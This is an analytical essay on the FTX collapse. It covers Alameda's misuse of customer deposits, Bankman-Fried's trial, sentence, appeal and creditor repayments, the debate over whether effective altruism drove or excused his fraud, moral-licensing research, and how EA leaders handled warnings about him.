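### How Alameda got access to deposits

Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, and by 2022 its customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. Alameda was the exchange's largest customer and its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could trade quickly. Parker explains that FTX gave Alameda a line of credit in return and let its account go below zero. A market maker may have a legitimate use for some credit, but Alameda's limit reached $65 billion, more than the firm's net worth of a little over $40 billion at the end of 2021.

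FTX's main protection as a lender was to close a customer's positions automatically if losses used up the collateral, much as a stockbroker does. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (Williams, Kudla and colleagues, 2024) describes how Bankman-Fried had Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, change the code for Alameda, the exchange's biggest borrower. A feature called "allow negative" let Alameda's balance fall below zero, and another change exempted it from automatic closure. The memorandum is a prosecution brief, but Wang himself testified to Alameda's special privileges.

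Alameda could also get at customers' money without using the credit line. FTX told customers to wire dollar deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them in the name of a company called North Dimension. Alameda then moved the money into its other accounts and spent it.

Customers had little chance of discovering any of this. When they logged in, they saw a balance they could supposedly withdraw at any time. FTX's terms of service said that customers' digital assets could not be lent to FTX, and Bankman-Fried told Congress that the exchange protected customer assets against misuse. FTX's customers also lacked the protections that bank customers have. Banks lend out deposits too, but their customers know this, regulators require them to hold capital against losses, and in the United States the government insures most accounts up to $250,000.

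On appeal, Bankman-Fried's lawyers pointed out that some customers had signed up for margin trading, which involves lending and borrowing. Parker replied that not all of them had, and that no one had agreed to let FTX send their money to Alameda under false pretences. Unlike someone who knowingly makes a leveraged bet on BitMEX, even FTX's margin traders had not accepted the risk that FTX took with their money.

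The deposits paid for investments in other companies, property in the Bahamas, political donations and some of Bankman-Fried's personal expenses. Williams and colleagues add that he made charitable donations with other people's money and still took credit for them.

### June 2022

The fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 cut Alameda's net worth by three quarters in roughly six months, to about $10 billion by June. Its lenders began to call in their loans.

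If Alameda had told its lenders that it could not pay on time, Bankman-Fried might have lost the firm, and the lenders might have lost part of their money. But they had chosen to lend to a cryptocurrency trading firm. Caroline Ellison, who was then running Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money instead. She also testified that he had her send a lender a false balance sheet that made Alameda look richer than it was.

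Repaying the lenders shifted Alameda's debt from creditors who had agreed to the risk and were asking for their money to customers who had not agreed to it and did not know they had lent any. The repayments did not reduce Alameda's losses or its total debt.

Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, learned later in 2022 that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from the exchange. He testified that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" when this came up. Bankman-Fried told the jury that he first learned in October of an $8 billion negative balance, which surprised him. The jury's guilty verdict is hard to reconcile with his account.

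Stopping in June would have been expensive for Bankman-Fried. An owner close to ruin has a reason to keep gambling with creditors' money, because a recovery would save the business and a further fall would mostly hurt the creditors. This incentive exists whether the owner plans to spend the profits or give them away. Williams and colleagues argue that Bankman-Fried had several chances in 2021 and 2022 to end the misuse of deposits and chose to continue each time.

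### The November collapse

On November 2, 2022, a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of the firm's apparent wealth was in FTT, a token FTX had created, and in other tokens linked to the exchange. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that Binance would sell more than $500 million of FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX soon could not pay them.

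Bankman-Fried tweeted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." At trial he defended the tweet by saying Alameda still had about $10 billion more in assets than in debts, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. He said he deleted the tweet after the market crashed and the surplus shrank to a little above zero.

Even if he believed the $10 billion figure, it was a poor reason to call deposits safe. Alameda had already lost $30 billion of net value between late 2021 and June 2022, three times the remaining cushion. The cushion also depended on confidence in FTX. If customers began to doubt the exchange, they would withdraw their money just as the FTX tokens held against their deposits lost value, and Alameda could not sell those tokens for anything near their book value.

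FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried, speaking from prison in October 2026, still called the collapse "a run on the bank". There was a run, but an exchange that keeps its customers' assets can survive one by returning them. FTX could not, because Alameda had spent the money.

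### What the witnesses said about risk and rules

The trial began in October 2023, and *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive* counts 21 witnesses over 19 days. Ellison gave the most important evidence about how Bankman-Fried thought. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian, did not think utilitarianism could justify rules against lying and stealing, and believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most good. She said he would make large bets on a coin flip if the possible gain was slightly bigger than the possible loss, and would even accept a flip that might destroy the world if winning would make it more than twice as good.

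Ellison said that working for Bankman-Fried had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal", and gave the false balance sheets and the use of customers' money as examples.

Others described more ordinary moral worries. Wang told the jury he had understood that using the deposits was wrong, because customers had not agreed to it and Bankman-Fried had publicly promised not to do it. Singh testified that he wanted to resign when he realised he was taking part in something "heinously criminal". Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, said Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money. Sun said he replied that the facts did not support any of the theories Sun could think of, and that Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all".

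Ellison, Wang and Singh were cooperating with prosecutors and hoped for lighter sentences, which gave them a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. But there was other evidence about the use of deposits. Christian Drappi, an Alameda engineer, described a secretly recorded meeting held while FTX was collapsing, before prosecutors had charged anyone. Ellison told staff there that Alameda had repaid its loans with customers' money, and when asked who had decided this, she said Sam had. Her testimony about Bankman-Fried's philosophy is harder to check, but it resembles what he told Tyler Cowen in public.

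Bankman-Fried testified that he had not defrauded anyone. He said his biggest mistake was not having a risk management team or even a chief risk officer. This explanation is hard to accept, because FTX had an automatic system for limiting its borrowers' losses and he had exempted Alameda from it, according to Williams and colleagues.

### Verdict and sentence

On November 2, 2023, the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The victims included FTX's customers, its investors and Alameda's lenders. Prosecutors asked for 40 to 50 years in prison. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years, followed by three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

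When Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried, he referred to the testimony about coin flips and described him as a man who would stake the survival of civilisation on a flip if the odds were very slightly in his favour. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had treated his crimes the same way, weighing what he could gain by getting away with them against the likelihood and consequences of being caught. Kaplan also thought there was a real risk that Bankman-Fried would do something very bad again.

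The calculation Kaplan described differs from the one in the argument for altruistic risk-taking, because someone who counts only the risk of punishment is calculating what is best for himself. A person who cares about the expected good done has to count the customers' losses in full, whether or not anyone finds out.

### What creditors got back

FTX's bankruptcy turned out better than almost anyone had expected. By July 2026 the estate listed total payouts of 105% for the main customer claims, 103% for lenders and other general creditors, and 120% for a class of small claims, according to EconoTimes. These rates apply only to claims the estate has accepted, and it was still working through disputed ones in October.

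The percentages refer to the dollar value of each claim on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, when cryptocurrency prices were very low. The court valued one bitcoin at about $16,900, so a customer who had held one would receive about $17,700 in all. For much of 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $100,000. Customers who had held dollars did better, but an extra 5% after more than two and a half years works out to less than 2% a year, well below the return on Treasury bills.

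Some victims needed their money in 2022 and could not wait for repayment in 2025. Williams and colleagues, who prosecuted the case, quote people who had lost their "entire life savings" or could no longer pay for a relative's medical care. The prosecutors also credit the repayments to the bankruptcy process and the seizure of assets, and say that Bankman-Fried's actions often made recovery harder.

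Kaplan rejected the argument from repayment, saying that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a shorter sentence for being able to pay the victim back. The thief exposed the victim to the risk of losing everything when he placed the bet, and winning does not change that. Judging the decision by its result would also mean that if two people took the same deposits and made the same investments, one could be guilty and the other innocent because of how the market moved.

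### The appeal

Bankman-Fried's appeal centred on repayment. He argued that FTX and Alameda were short of cash but had enough assets to pay everyone eventually, and that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from showing the jury how well his investments turned out. One example was a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic, which was later worth $1 billion to $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*.

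The appeals court rejected this on June 12, 2026, and upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court had held that using an important lie to get someone to hand over money under a contract is fraud, even if the liar doesn't want that person to end up poorer. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, explains that after such a lie it doesn't matter whether the investments paid off. Parker added that taking the money temporarily is enough. The customers were victims of fraud as soon as their money went to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed he would return it.

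Parker also noted that the jury did hear Bankman-Fried say he expected to repay everyone. Kaplan had limited how much more Bankman-Fried could say about this, partly because further testimony might have misled jurors about what the law required.

The forfeiture is easier to question. Courthouse News reported that at the November 2025 hearing, the judges pressed the government on how $11 billion related to the victims' losses if the victims were going to get their money back. Parker acknowledged that the sum was very large for a case in which many victims might be repaid in full, but Congress had tied forfeiture to what the offender obtained. The court accepted that the order was a punishment and upheld it, even though Bankman-Fried will probably never be able to pay most of it.

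A judge has also refused Bankman-Fried a new trial, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). On September 10, 2026, he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that the petition raises the issues of whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the "crushing fine" is constitutional. The government's reply was due on November 16, and as of late October the Court had not set a date for deciding whether to hear the case.

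### A bet with $8 billion of deposits

A simplified example shows why a donor might be tempted to bet customers' deposits, and what is wrong with the calculation. The figures do not describe FTX's accounts. A donor has $1 billion of their own and holds another $8 billion that belongs to customers. The donor bets all $9 billion on a fair coin toss that will either double the money or lose it.

| | Before the toss | After a win | After a loss | Average result |
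|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | $1 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| Customers | $8 billion | $8 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
| Total | $9 billion | $18 billion | $0 | $9 billion |

The toss is fair, so it creates no wealth on average. The donor's expected wealth rises from $1 billion to $5 billion because the customers' expected wealth falls by $4 billion, and the customers did not agree to take that risk. The gain makes the bet look excellent for someone who plans to give the money away, but betting only the original $1 billion would have left the donor's expected wealth unchanged.

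A donor who ignores the customers' money would accept even terrible odds. With a 20% chance of winning, the donor's average result is still $2 billion, twice the starting amount, but the average total for the donor and customers combined falls from $9 billion to $3.6 billion. To such a donor, any chance of winning above 10% looks worthwhile.

Favorable odds make only a small difference. With a 51% chance of winning, the average total rises to $9.18 billion, so the bet creates $180 million on average. But the donor's expected gain is $4.1 billion, and the remaining $3.92 billion of that gain comes from the customers. A brilliant investor using other people's deposits could therefore mistake money transferred from customers for a return on skill.

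The donor could remove the transfer by paying the customers fairly for the risk. On a fair toss, they would need $16 billion after a win to make up for getting nothing after a loss. The donor would then have $2 billion after a win and nothing after a loss, the same as from betting the original $1 billion alone.

Many customers would refuse even those terms. Most of FTX's customers were presumably saving for themselves, so extra money would lose its value faster for them than for a donor. Suppose a customer has $100,000, keeps half of it on the exchange, and faces an even chance of losing that half. The average result is $75,000, but at a relative risk aversion of 2 the gamble is only as good as having about $67,000 for certain. The argument for altruistic risk-taking relies on this same difference between donors and savers, and it implies that savers should carry less risk than donors, so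 it counts against moving a donor's risk onto savers.

The donor might reply that charities would do more good with the $4 billion than the customers would. But being risk-neutral about good done does not settle whether that could justify stealing the money. The donor could avoid this question by asking the customers for permission, but FTX had promised them not to use their money at all.

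## Whether altruism was the motive or the excuse at FTX

The jury had to decide whether Bankman-Fried committed fraud, not why, and people still disagree about his motive. Critics of effective altruism often conflate three claims. The first is that the movement's ideas led him to take the risks that ruined FTX. The second is that he acted out of greed, ambition or a love of gambling, and the ideas gave him an excuse. The third is that his reputation as an altruist won him staff, loans and goodwill that he would not otherwise have had.

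Three claims about Sam Bankman-Fried's altruism could all be true, but each needs different evidence. If effective altruism drove his risk-taking, we should find choices that a selfish owner in his place would not have made. If it was an excuse, we should find that he followed it only when it suited him. If his reputation for altruism helped him, we should find employees, lenders or customers who dealt with him because of it, whether or not he was sincere.

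### Whether the ideas led to the risks

The financial journalist David Z. Morris blames the ideas most directly, in his 2025 book *Stealing the Future*. According to Beck's (2026) review, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Morris allows for some greed and negligence but thinks the main cause was Bankman-Fried's belief, learned from effective altruists, that good ends justify the means. Beck considers Bankman-Fried's 20-minute speech at his sentencing Morris's best evidence. Bankman-Fried insisted again in the speech that FTX would have survived if nobody had leaked Alameda's balance sheet, and Morris detects an underlying belief that Bankman-Fried's goals had justified his actions.

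Bankman-Fried's speech to the judge is weak evidence for this. He later argued in his appeal that FTX could have repaid everyone, so he had a legal reason to tell the judge the same thing. Saying that the money was safe is also different from saying that it was right to take it. Beck doubts Morris's thesis too, because Morris himself describes an addictive gambling personality that could explain at least as much.

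During the trial, the law professor Eric Posner offered a more specific account in *The strange case of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Posner, 2023), drawing on *Going Infinite*, a sympathetic book by the journalist Michael Lewis. According to Lewis, even when Bankman-Fried had promised to attend a meeting, he calculated the expected value of going and compared it with whatever else he could be doing. Posner suggests that he treated FTX the same way. On this reading, the fraud was a gamble, and Bankman-Fried knew that it could lead to a long prison sentence but considered that tiny next to a chance of saving humanity.

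Lewis's stories show that Bankman-Fried multiplied probabilities by payoffs, but a selfish person can do that too. Judge Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had weighed what he stood to gain against the risk of getting caught. Posner's version is right only if he was counting the benefits to humanity, and his habit of calculating doesn't show that he was.

In *FTX*, an essay from the week after the collapse, the writer Erik Hoel answers people who said that Bankman-Fried had misunderstood effective altruism and should have read about rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules do the most good instead of judging each act separately. Hoel points out that Bankman-Fried had written about it on his blog in 2012. There he called himself an act utilitarian, someone who does judge each act separately, and argued that the two views end up the same. Whenever breaking a rule would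 do more good, one can add an exception to it, until the rules recommend whatever act utilitarianism does. Hoel concludes that Bankman-Fried knew the debate well, and that his beliefs were ordinary for the movement except that he took them so literally.

The blog is good evidence that Bankman-Fried held a theory on which stealing could sometimes be right, but it makes it less likely that effective altruists taught it to him. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism back to childhood and credits MacAskill with persuading him that earning to give was the way to act on it. Hoel also doubts that rules against lying or misusing people's money ever mattered much to effective altruists. But Pummer and MacAskill had included side constraints in their definition of the movement in 2019, so its leaders did not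 invent them after FTX failed, though this doesn't show how seriously young members took them.

In *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, written in the weeks after the collapse, Vipul Naik makes the narrower and more defensible claim that effective altruist ideas were at least part of the reason Bankman-Fried took extreme risks. Naik quotes Bankman-Fried telling a student group at Stanford that people who earn to give should probably choose a path where the median donation is zero or close to it. Bankman-Fried also said that if they thought they had more than a 30% chance of reaching their target, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough.

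Other effective altruists encouraged this attitude. Wiblin had agreed with much of it in the 80,000 Hours interview. *Be more ambitious*, an article from the same organisation, used Bankman-Fried as a case study and told readers that too little confidence was a bigger danger for them than too much. It also advised them to limit their downsides, but Naik points out that the safeguards it listed, such as savings and good health, protect the person taking the risk and not the customers, employees, or charities that come to depend on the money.

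Naik thinks the main mistake in this reasoning was assuming that the worst outcome for a donor is having nothing left to give. Under that assumption, it would be no worse for the owner of an exchange to owe customers $8 billion than to be broke.

Naik also asks why success did not make Bankman-Fried more careful. As a company grows, its founder usually has more to lose and becomes attached to the business. Bankman-Fried's beliefs may have weakened both reasons for caution. If every dollar does the same amount of good, a favourable bet looks as attractive when the company is worth $5 billion as when it is worth $5 million. And if the company is only a way to make money for charity, its owner may not mind gambling with it. Investors, customers and regulators usually restrain founders too. Naik thinks they failed to do so at FTX for reasons that had little to do with altruism, such as the secrecy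 of a small inner circle and the novelty of the industry.

Naik then imagines Bankman-Fried's career without these ideas. If nobody had recommended earning to give, he might have gone to work on animal welfare. If nobody had urged him to be ambitious, he might have stayed at Jane Street and donated from his salary. If he had believed in diminishing returns, he would probably have left after Alameda's early success and given the money away. Naik admits this is all uncertain.

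This is fairly strong evidence that altruism motivated Bankman-Fried's risk-taking, since he said publicly that he took big risks for altruistic reasons and prominent people in the movement agreed with him. It is much weaker evidence that altruism motivated the theft. Someone can start an exchange that will probably fail without ever touching customers' deposits, and Naik thinks the movement has, at least in what it says, emphasized integrity more than most people do. To go from taking big risks to committing fraud, Bankman-Fried would also have had to believe that rules against lying and stealing did not apply to him, and Ellison testified that he believed this.

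### Whether the ideas were an excuse

A few days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged Twitter messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist involved in effective altruism. Futurism reported that Piper asked whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". Bankman-Fried replied "Yeah", then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He also described a "dumb game" in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them.

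Many people took this as a confession that he had never cared about effective altruism. But a forum discussion, *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, points out that Piper had been asking about his earlier statements that there are moral limits on what people may do for a good cause. People can therefore quote the exchange as evidence either that he was a sincere utilitarian who only pretended to accept those limits, or that he was a con man who used altruism as cover.

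About two weeks later he rejected the second reading. "EA, I happen to care about deeply," he told Axios in *Sam Bankman-Fried on what was real, what was "corporate bullshit"* (2022). He said it was some of FTX's many licences that had been for show.

It is hard to know how much weight to give either statement. Bankman-Fried later said he had thought he was talking to a friend, in which case he may have been unusually candid with Piper. Piper denied they were friends, and had emailed him from a work account to say an article was coming. By the time he spoke to Axios, he was trying to persuade the public that he was incompetent rather than dishonest, so he had an obvious reason to sound sincere.

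Sam Bankman-Fried's spending is better evidence than his words, though it supports more than one reading. In Justia's *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023), the law professor Michael Dorf lists the attractions of his life, including a custom-designed beachfront compound in the Bahamas, the company of star athletes and a chance to lecture Congress. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had complained to other effective altruists about stories that Bankman-Fried slept on a beanbag and drove a Toyota Corolla, since they knew that Bankman-Fried lived in one of the most lavish properties in the Bahamas.

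However, Lewis reports that Bankman-Fried took no interest in the compound's luxuries and rarely left his office. Naik adds that the house was well within his means, and that someone who mainly wanted to live well could have sold his business after making a few hundred million dollars.

Bankman-Fried's spending on publicity is even weaker evidence of his motives, because a greedy owner and an altruistic one would both have wanted more customers and a better licence. An exchange needs enough buyers and sellers to trade with one another, and FTX already had dozens of competitors. Posner explains that Bankman-Fried paid celebrities such as the quarterback Tom Brady to attract customers, and gave to politicians in both parties hoping to get a licence to operate in the United States. FTX also spent about $2 billion on acquisitions "for regulatory purposes", according to documents that Reuters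 saw.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who worked with Bankman-Fried at Jane Street, makes a stronger argument for his sincerity in a review of *Going Infinite*. Lewis reports that Alameda made $30 million from trading in 2018. Its effective altruist investors took half, and most of the rest went on pay, severance and other expenses. The firm then donated $1.5 million while it was desperate for capital. Mowshowitz argues that a con man would not have done this, because he could have bought the same reputation for much less. Aaronson adds that Bankman-Fried was already donating at Jane Street, before he had a public image to protect.

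Mowshowitz describes Bankman-Fried as a habitual liar with little feeling for other people, who found in utilitarianism a number to maximise and a way to justify anything he wanted to do. This plausibly describes rationalisation, but people who rationalise usually believe the reasons they give. Bankman-Fried could have sincerely wanted to give away billions and also have loved gambling and winning, so that whenever he did the sums, another gamble seemed the altruistic choice. His indifference to luxury does not rule out selfish motives such as the love of winning.

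The most useful evidence comes from occasions when altruism and self-interest would have led to different choices. One was the decision in June 2022 to repay Alameda's lenders with customer deposits. An altruist who gave full weight to the customers' losses would have let the firm fail. Bankman-Fried seems to have set altruism aside when it would have meant losing the firm, but an optimist who expected to repay everyone and still have billions to donate could have made the same choice.

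Beck also sees signs in Bankman-Fried's later behaviour that he adopts beliefs when they are convenient. In January 2026, Bankman-Fried posted a thread from prison about why he had become a Republican in 2022, and he has praised President Trump while seeking a pardon. Beck suspects that his Republicanism is about as sincere as his effective altruism was. But the posts are weak evidence about what he believed in 2018, because almost anyone in prison until 2044 would be tempted to flatter a president who could release them.

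### Whether the ideas won him trust

It is easier to show that Bankman-Fried's reputation for altruism helped him than to show what motivated him. Nishad Singh said before the collapse that the company "couldn't have taken off without EA", and that all of its early employees and funding came from effective altruism. The wealthy effective altruists who lent to Alameda early on had a reason to trust a founder who shared their goals, and may have asked for less protection than a bank would have.

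Prosecutors pointed out that after Bankman-Fried began misusing deposits, he kept taking credit for gifts made with other people's money. FTX's Future Fund, which MacAskill helped lead, gave away $160 million in 2022, including $33 million to groups connected to him, according to Beck. Charities that rely on one rich person are badly placed to question how that person makes money. Georgetown University's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* argues that MacAskill's recruiting at MIT and his promotion of earning to give made strategic sense for a movement that needed donors, but guaranteed that its agenda would stay close to the donors' interests.

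Habryka says that almost every movement leader he asked told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. They would only talk in confidence, and seemed afraid that Bankman-Fried would retaliate. Outsiders had no way to learn about these warnings, but they could easily find articles about a frugal billionaire who planned to give everything away.

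The claim about trust is weaker for FTX's customers, who had far more money at stake than its early backers. Posner suggests customers came for the good terms, which FTX could offer because Alameda was using deposits to take the other side of their trades. Advertising and the promise that deposits were safe would have attracted them too. A few may have felt safer with an owner who didn't seem to want the money for himself, but it is hard to find evidence that many chose FTX for that reason.

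Some of the people who tried to stop Bankman-Fried also came from the movement. If Singh was right that the first employees were effective altruists, then so were the colleagues who left Alameda in 2018 over risk and ethics.

### Three replies

Defenders of earning to give point out that most people who do it break no laws. Dorf (2022), in *(Re-)Assessing Effective Altruism and Earning to Give After Sam Bankman-Fried*, argues that the FTX case does not refute earning to give, even if Bankman-Fried was insincere. Someone who raises money for a children's hospital and spends it on a beach house does not discredit children's hospitals. Aaronson similarly condemns Bankman-Fried for gambling with deposits and lying about it, but refuses to condemn an imaginary Bankman-Fried who made the same fortune honestly and gave it away.

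This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that earning to give is fraudulent in itself, but the idea could still make fraud more common. If it doubled the rate of serious fraud among financiers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, 99.8% of the people who followed it would still be honest. Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to compare financiers who earn to give with those who don't.

Dorf also shows that the defence needs a moral limit. He imagines a Robin Hood who could either entertain children in hospital or rob banks and give the money to the poor. Deposit insurance would spread the loss thinly over many fairly comfortable people, and the money would do far more good in a poor country. By a simple calculation he should rob banks, but Dorf hopes that most readers will think this is wrong. A legal business can raise the same problem. If the founder of Amazon planned to give his fortune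 away, and better warehouse conditions would reduce the good his donations did by more than they would help the workers, then by the same calculation he should refuse the improvements. Dorf concludes that earning to give can be defended for people who run ethical businesses, but that they are probably a minority of those who set out to become billionaires.

Another reply is that people commit similar frauds without altruism playing any part. Hoffman (2022) argues that FTX cheated its customers "in a way that is normal for cryptocurrency", because loose regulation let firms borrow and make promises far more aggressively than they could elsewhere. This shows that effective altruism was not necessary for such a fraud, but it could still have contributed to this one. Beck's comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, helps the movement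 less than it first appears to, because Holmes, though not an effective altruist, also believed that her company would do great good for the world. Her case suggests that other noble missions can be just as dangerous.

Defenders also say that a careful altruist would have refused the bets. Naik thinks FTX could have done more good if Bankman-Fried had stopped once he had about $1 billion for charity, which would have been enough to start a pattern of giving that other donors could continue. Bankman-Fried should also have expected his estimates to be too optimistic and counted the harm to depositors. One of Naik's readers adds that Bankman-Fried ignored the damage a scandal would do to the causes he supported.

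Another reader explains why advice that suits most startups could be dangerous at an exchange. Most startups fail and a few succeed enormously, so founders who judge by the typical result will take too little risk. An exchange usually makes steady profits and very occasionally collapses, so the same habit will lead its owner to take too much risk.

These are good reasons to think he calculated badly. Many critics would agree, but say that this is the danger of letting people decide by calculation whether to keep a promise. Posner suggests that the nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick might have seen the case as a lesson in what happens when fallible people reason this way. A person who treats other people's deposits as off limits is protected even when his forecasts are wrong.

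### Experiments on good deeds and dishonesty

Psychologists have studied whether doing good makes people feel entitled to behave badly afterwards, an effect called moral licensing. In a typical experiment, some participants do or remember a good deed, others do something neutral, and then everyone gets a chance to cheat or behave selfishly. Researchers express the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

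The evidence that good deeds license bad ones is mixed. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 participants and found a reliable licensing effect only in studies that measured bad behaviour directly. The effect size in those studies was 0.25, which means that a random person from the good-deed group would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 57% of the time. In studies that asked people for a small favour and then a larger one, good deeds led to more good deeds, with an effect size of 0.44.

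Researchers may also have exaggerated licensing by publishing mainly the experiments that worked. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this in two ways and got effects of 0.18 and –0.05. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the field's founding experiments with 932 Americans. Some participants could first easily show they were not prejudiced, by choosing an outstanding job applicant who was female or Black. In the original study, this made people more willing to say that a different job suited men or white people. In the repeat, the effect was close to zero for race and reversed for gender.

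*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) may explain why the results vary so much. Rotella, Jung and colleagues analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, and compared those in which other people could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.51 when people were watching and –0.01 when nobody was. This suggests that good deeds mainly give people a reputation that lets them get away with a little more in public. It offers little support for the idea that Bankman-Fried's donations made him feel entitled to take deposits, since he did that in secret. Rotella and colleagues also say they would not expect someone to steal a car after giving to charity.

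Other experiments test whether people cheat more when somebody else will benefit, which is closer to the reasoning that critics attribute to him. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, had participants roll a die in private 20 times. Before each roll, they saw a number from a supposed partner, who was really a computer, and they could win money only by reporting the same number. For half of the participants, a win also meant a small donation to a charity of their choice. An honest player would match the partner about 3.3 times on average. The median number of reported matches was 3 without the donation and 4 or 5 with it, depending on whether the partner seemed honest. In the researchers' statistical model, the donation raised the number of reported matches by about a third.

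The experiment resembles earning to give, because people who cheated could make money for themselves and for charity at the same time. But the effect was clear only when the partner also seemed to be cheating. When the partner seemed honest, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Larger collections of studies have similarly mixed results. *Collaborative Dishonesty* covers 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people who could lie to increase their group's profits. They lied more when their partners lied and as the task went on, but Mokos and colleagues found neither pattern. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* tested whether people lie more when they feel committed to another person, and found an effect of only 0.04 across seven preregistered studies with 7,566 participants. People who had taken an oath of honesty lied less.

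In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Guy Kahane and colleagues examined whether people who care about everyone equally are also more willing to harm some people to help others. Utilitarianism recommends both attitudes, but they found that the two were independent in the general public. People who cared about everyone equally tended to be more empathetic, while those who accepted harm as a means scored higher for mild psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely associated. Concern for strangers does not seem to make ordinary people more willing to harm others, but people who study a theory that recommends both attitudes may come to accept both, or people who already hold both may be drawn to the theory. An earlier comparison found that effective altruists endorse both more strongly than other people do.

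These experiments can't show why one man took billions of dollars over several years. They measure average differences between groups, mostly in tasks where little is at stake and nobody gets hurt. Even a large average effect might not have applied to him. In the dice game, three participants claimed to have matched their partner's number all 20 times, which an honest player would almost never do. Two were also winning money for charity, and the third was playing only for money.

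## How the movement answered after FTX

### Warnings before the collapse

People who had worked with Bankman-Fried began telling leaders of effective altruism in 2018 that he was dishonest. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a 2023 investigation, traces the warnings to a dispute at Alameda that spring. Four executives offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed on as chief executive. He refused, so they resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

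In a document prepared for the meeting, the executives accused Bankman-Fried of misreporting numbers, failing to tell investors about poor results and dismissing requests for better accounting. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, told TIME that he did not distinguish between the firm's own capital and the money it traded with: "It was all one pool." FTX's customers later discovered that he had not kept their deposits separate from Alameda's money either.

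According to TIME's sources, Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. At least three people warned MacAskill personally. Some sources said the leaders played down the concerns as a typical startup squabble. In an email that TIME saw, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor".

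Most of these sources were anonymous, and some had fallen out with Bankman-Fried. A few leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time running the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nobody warned of a specific crime, and the former Alameda employees said they had not foreseen fraud on this scale. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

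The leaders could not have learned from these warnings that FTX would take its customers' deposits, but they did have reason to be careful about recommending Bankman-Fried. Yet in 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter and asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried as a possible partner, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Bankman-Fried had left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, after senior figures debated whether he should be on it, but the Centre never told the public why. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* came out only after the bankruptcy, too late to help people decide whether to work for him or trust FTX with their savings.

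Ten weeks before the collapse, Karnofsky, whom TIME names as having received warnings, published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argued that trying to maximise anything is dangerous unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing, because someone who maximises one quantity will sacrifice everything else for it, including things whose importance they have not noticed. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they disagree about what that is and cannot measure it reliably.

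Before FTX failed, Karnofsky was fairly reassured by how effective altruists behaved. He thought most of them avoided the danger because they were moderate people with good judgement, although the ideas themselves gave them too little guidance. He worried that this protection might not last as the movement grew. After the failure, he wrote that he would make the part of his piece about avoiding the pitfalls less reassuring, and that he was not sure what to do about the problem. TIME's report makes his original optimism look even weaker, because he had relied on the judgement of people like those who had heard the complaints about Alameda.

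### What MacAskill said

The Future Fund's five-person team, which included MacAskill and Beckstead, resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had paid for their grants, and that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. Charities that had hired people because they were promised grants had to find the money elsewhere.

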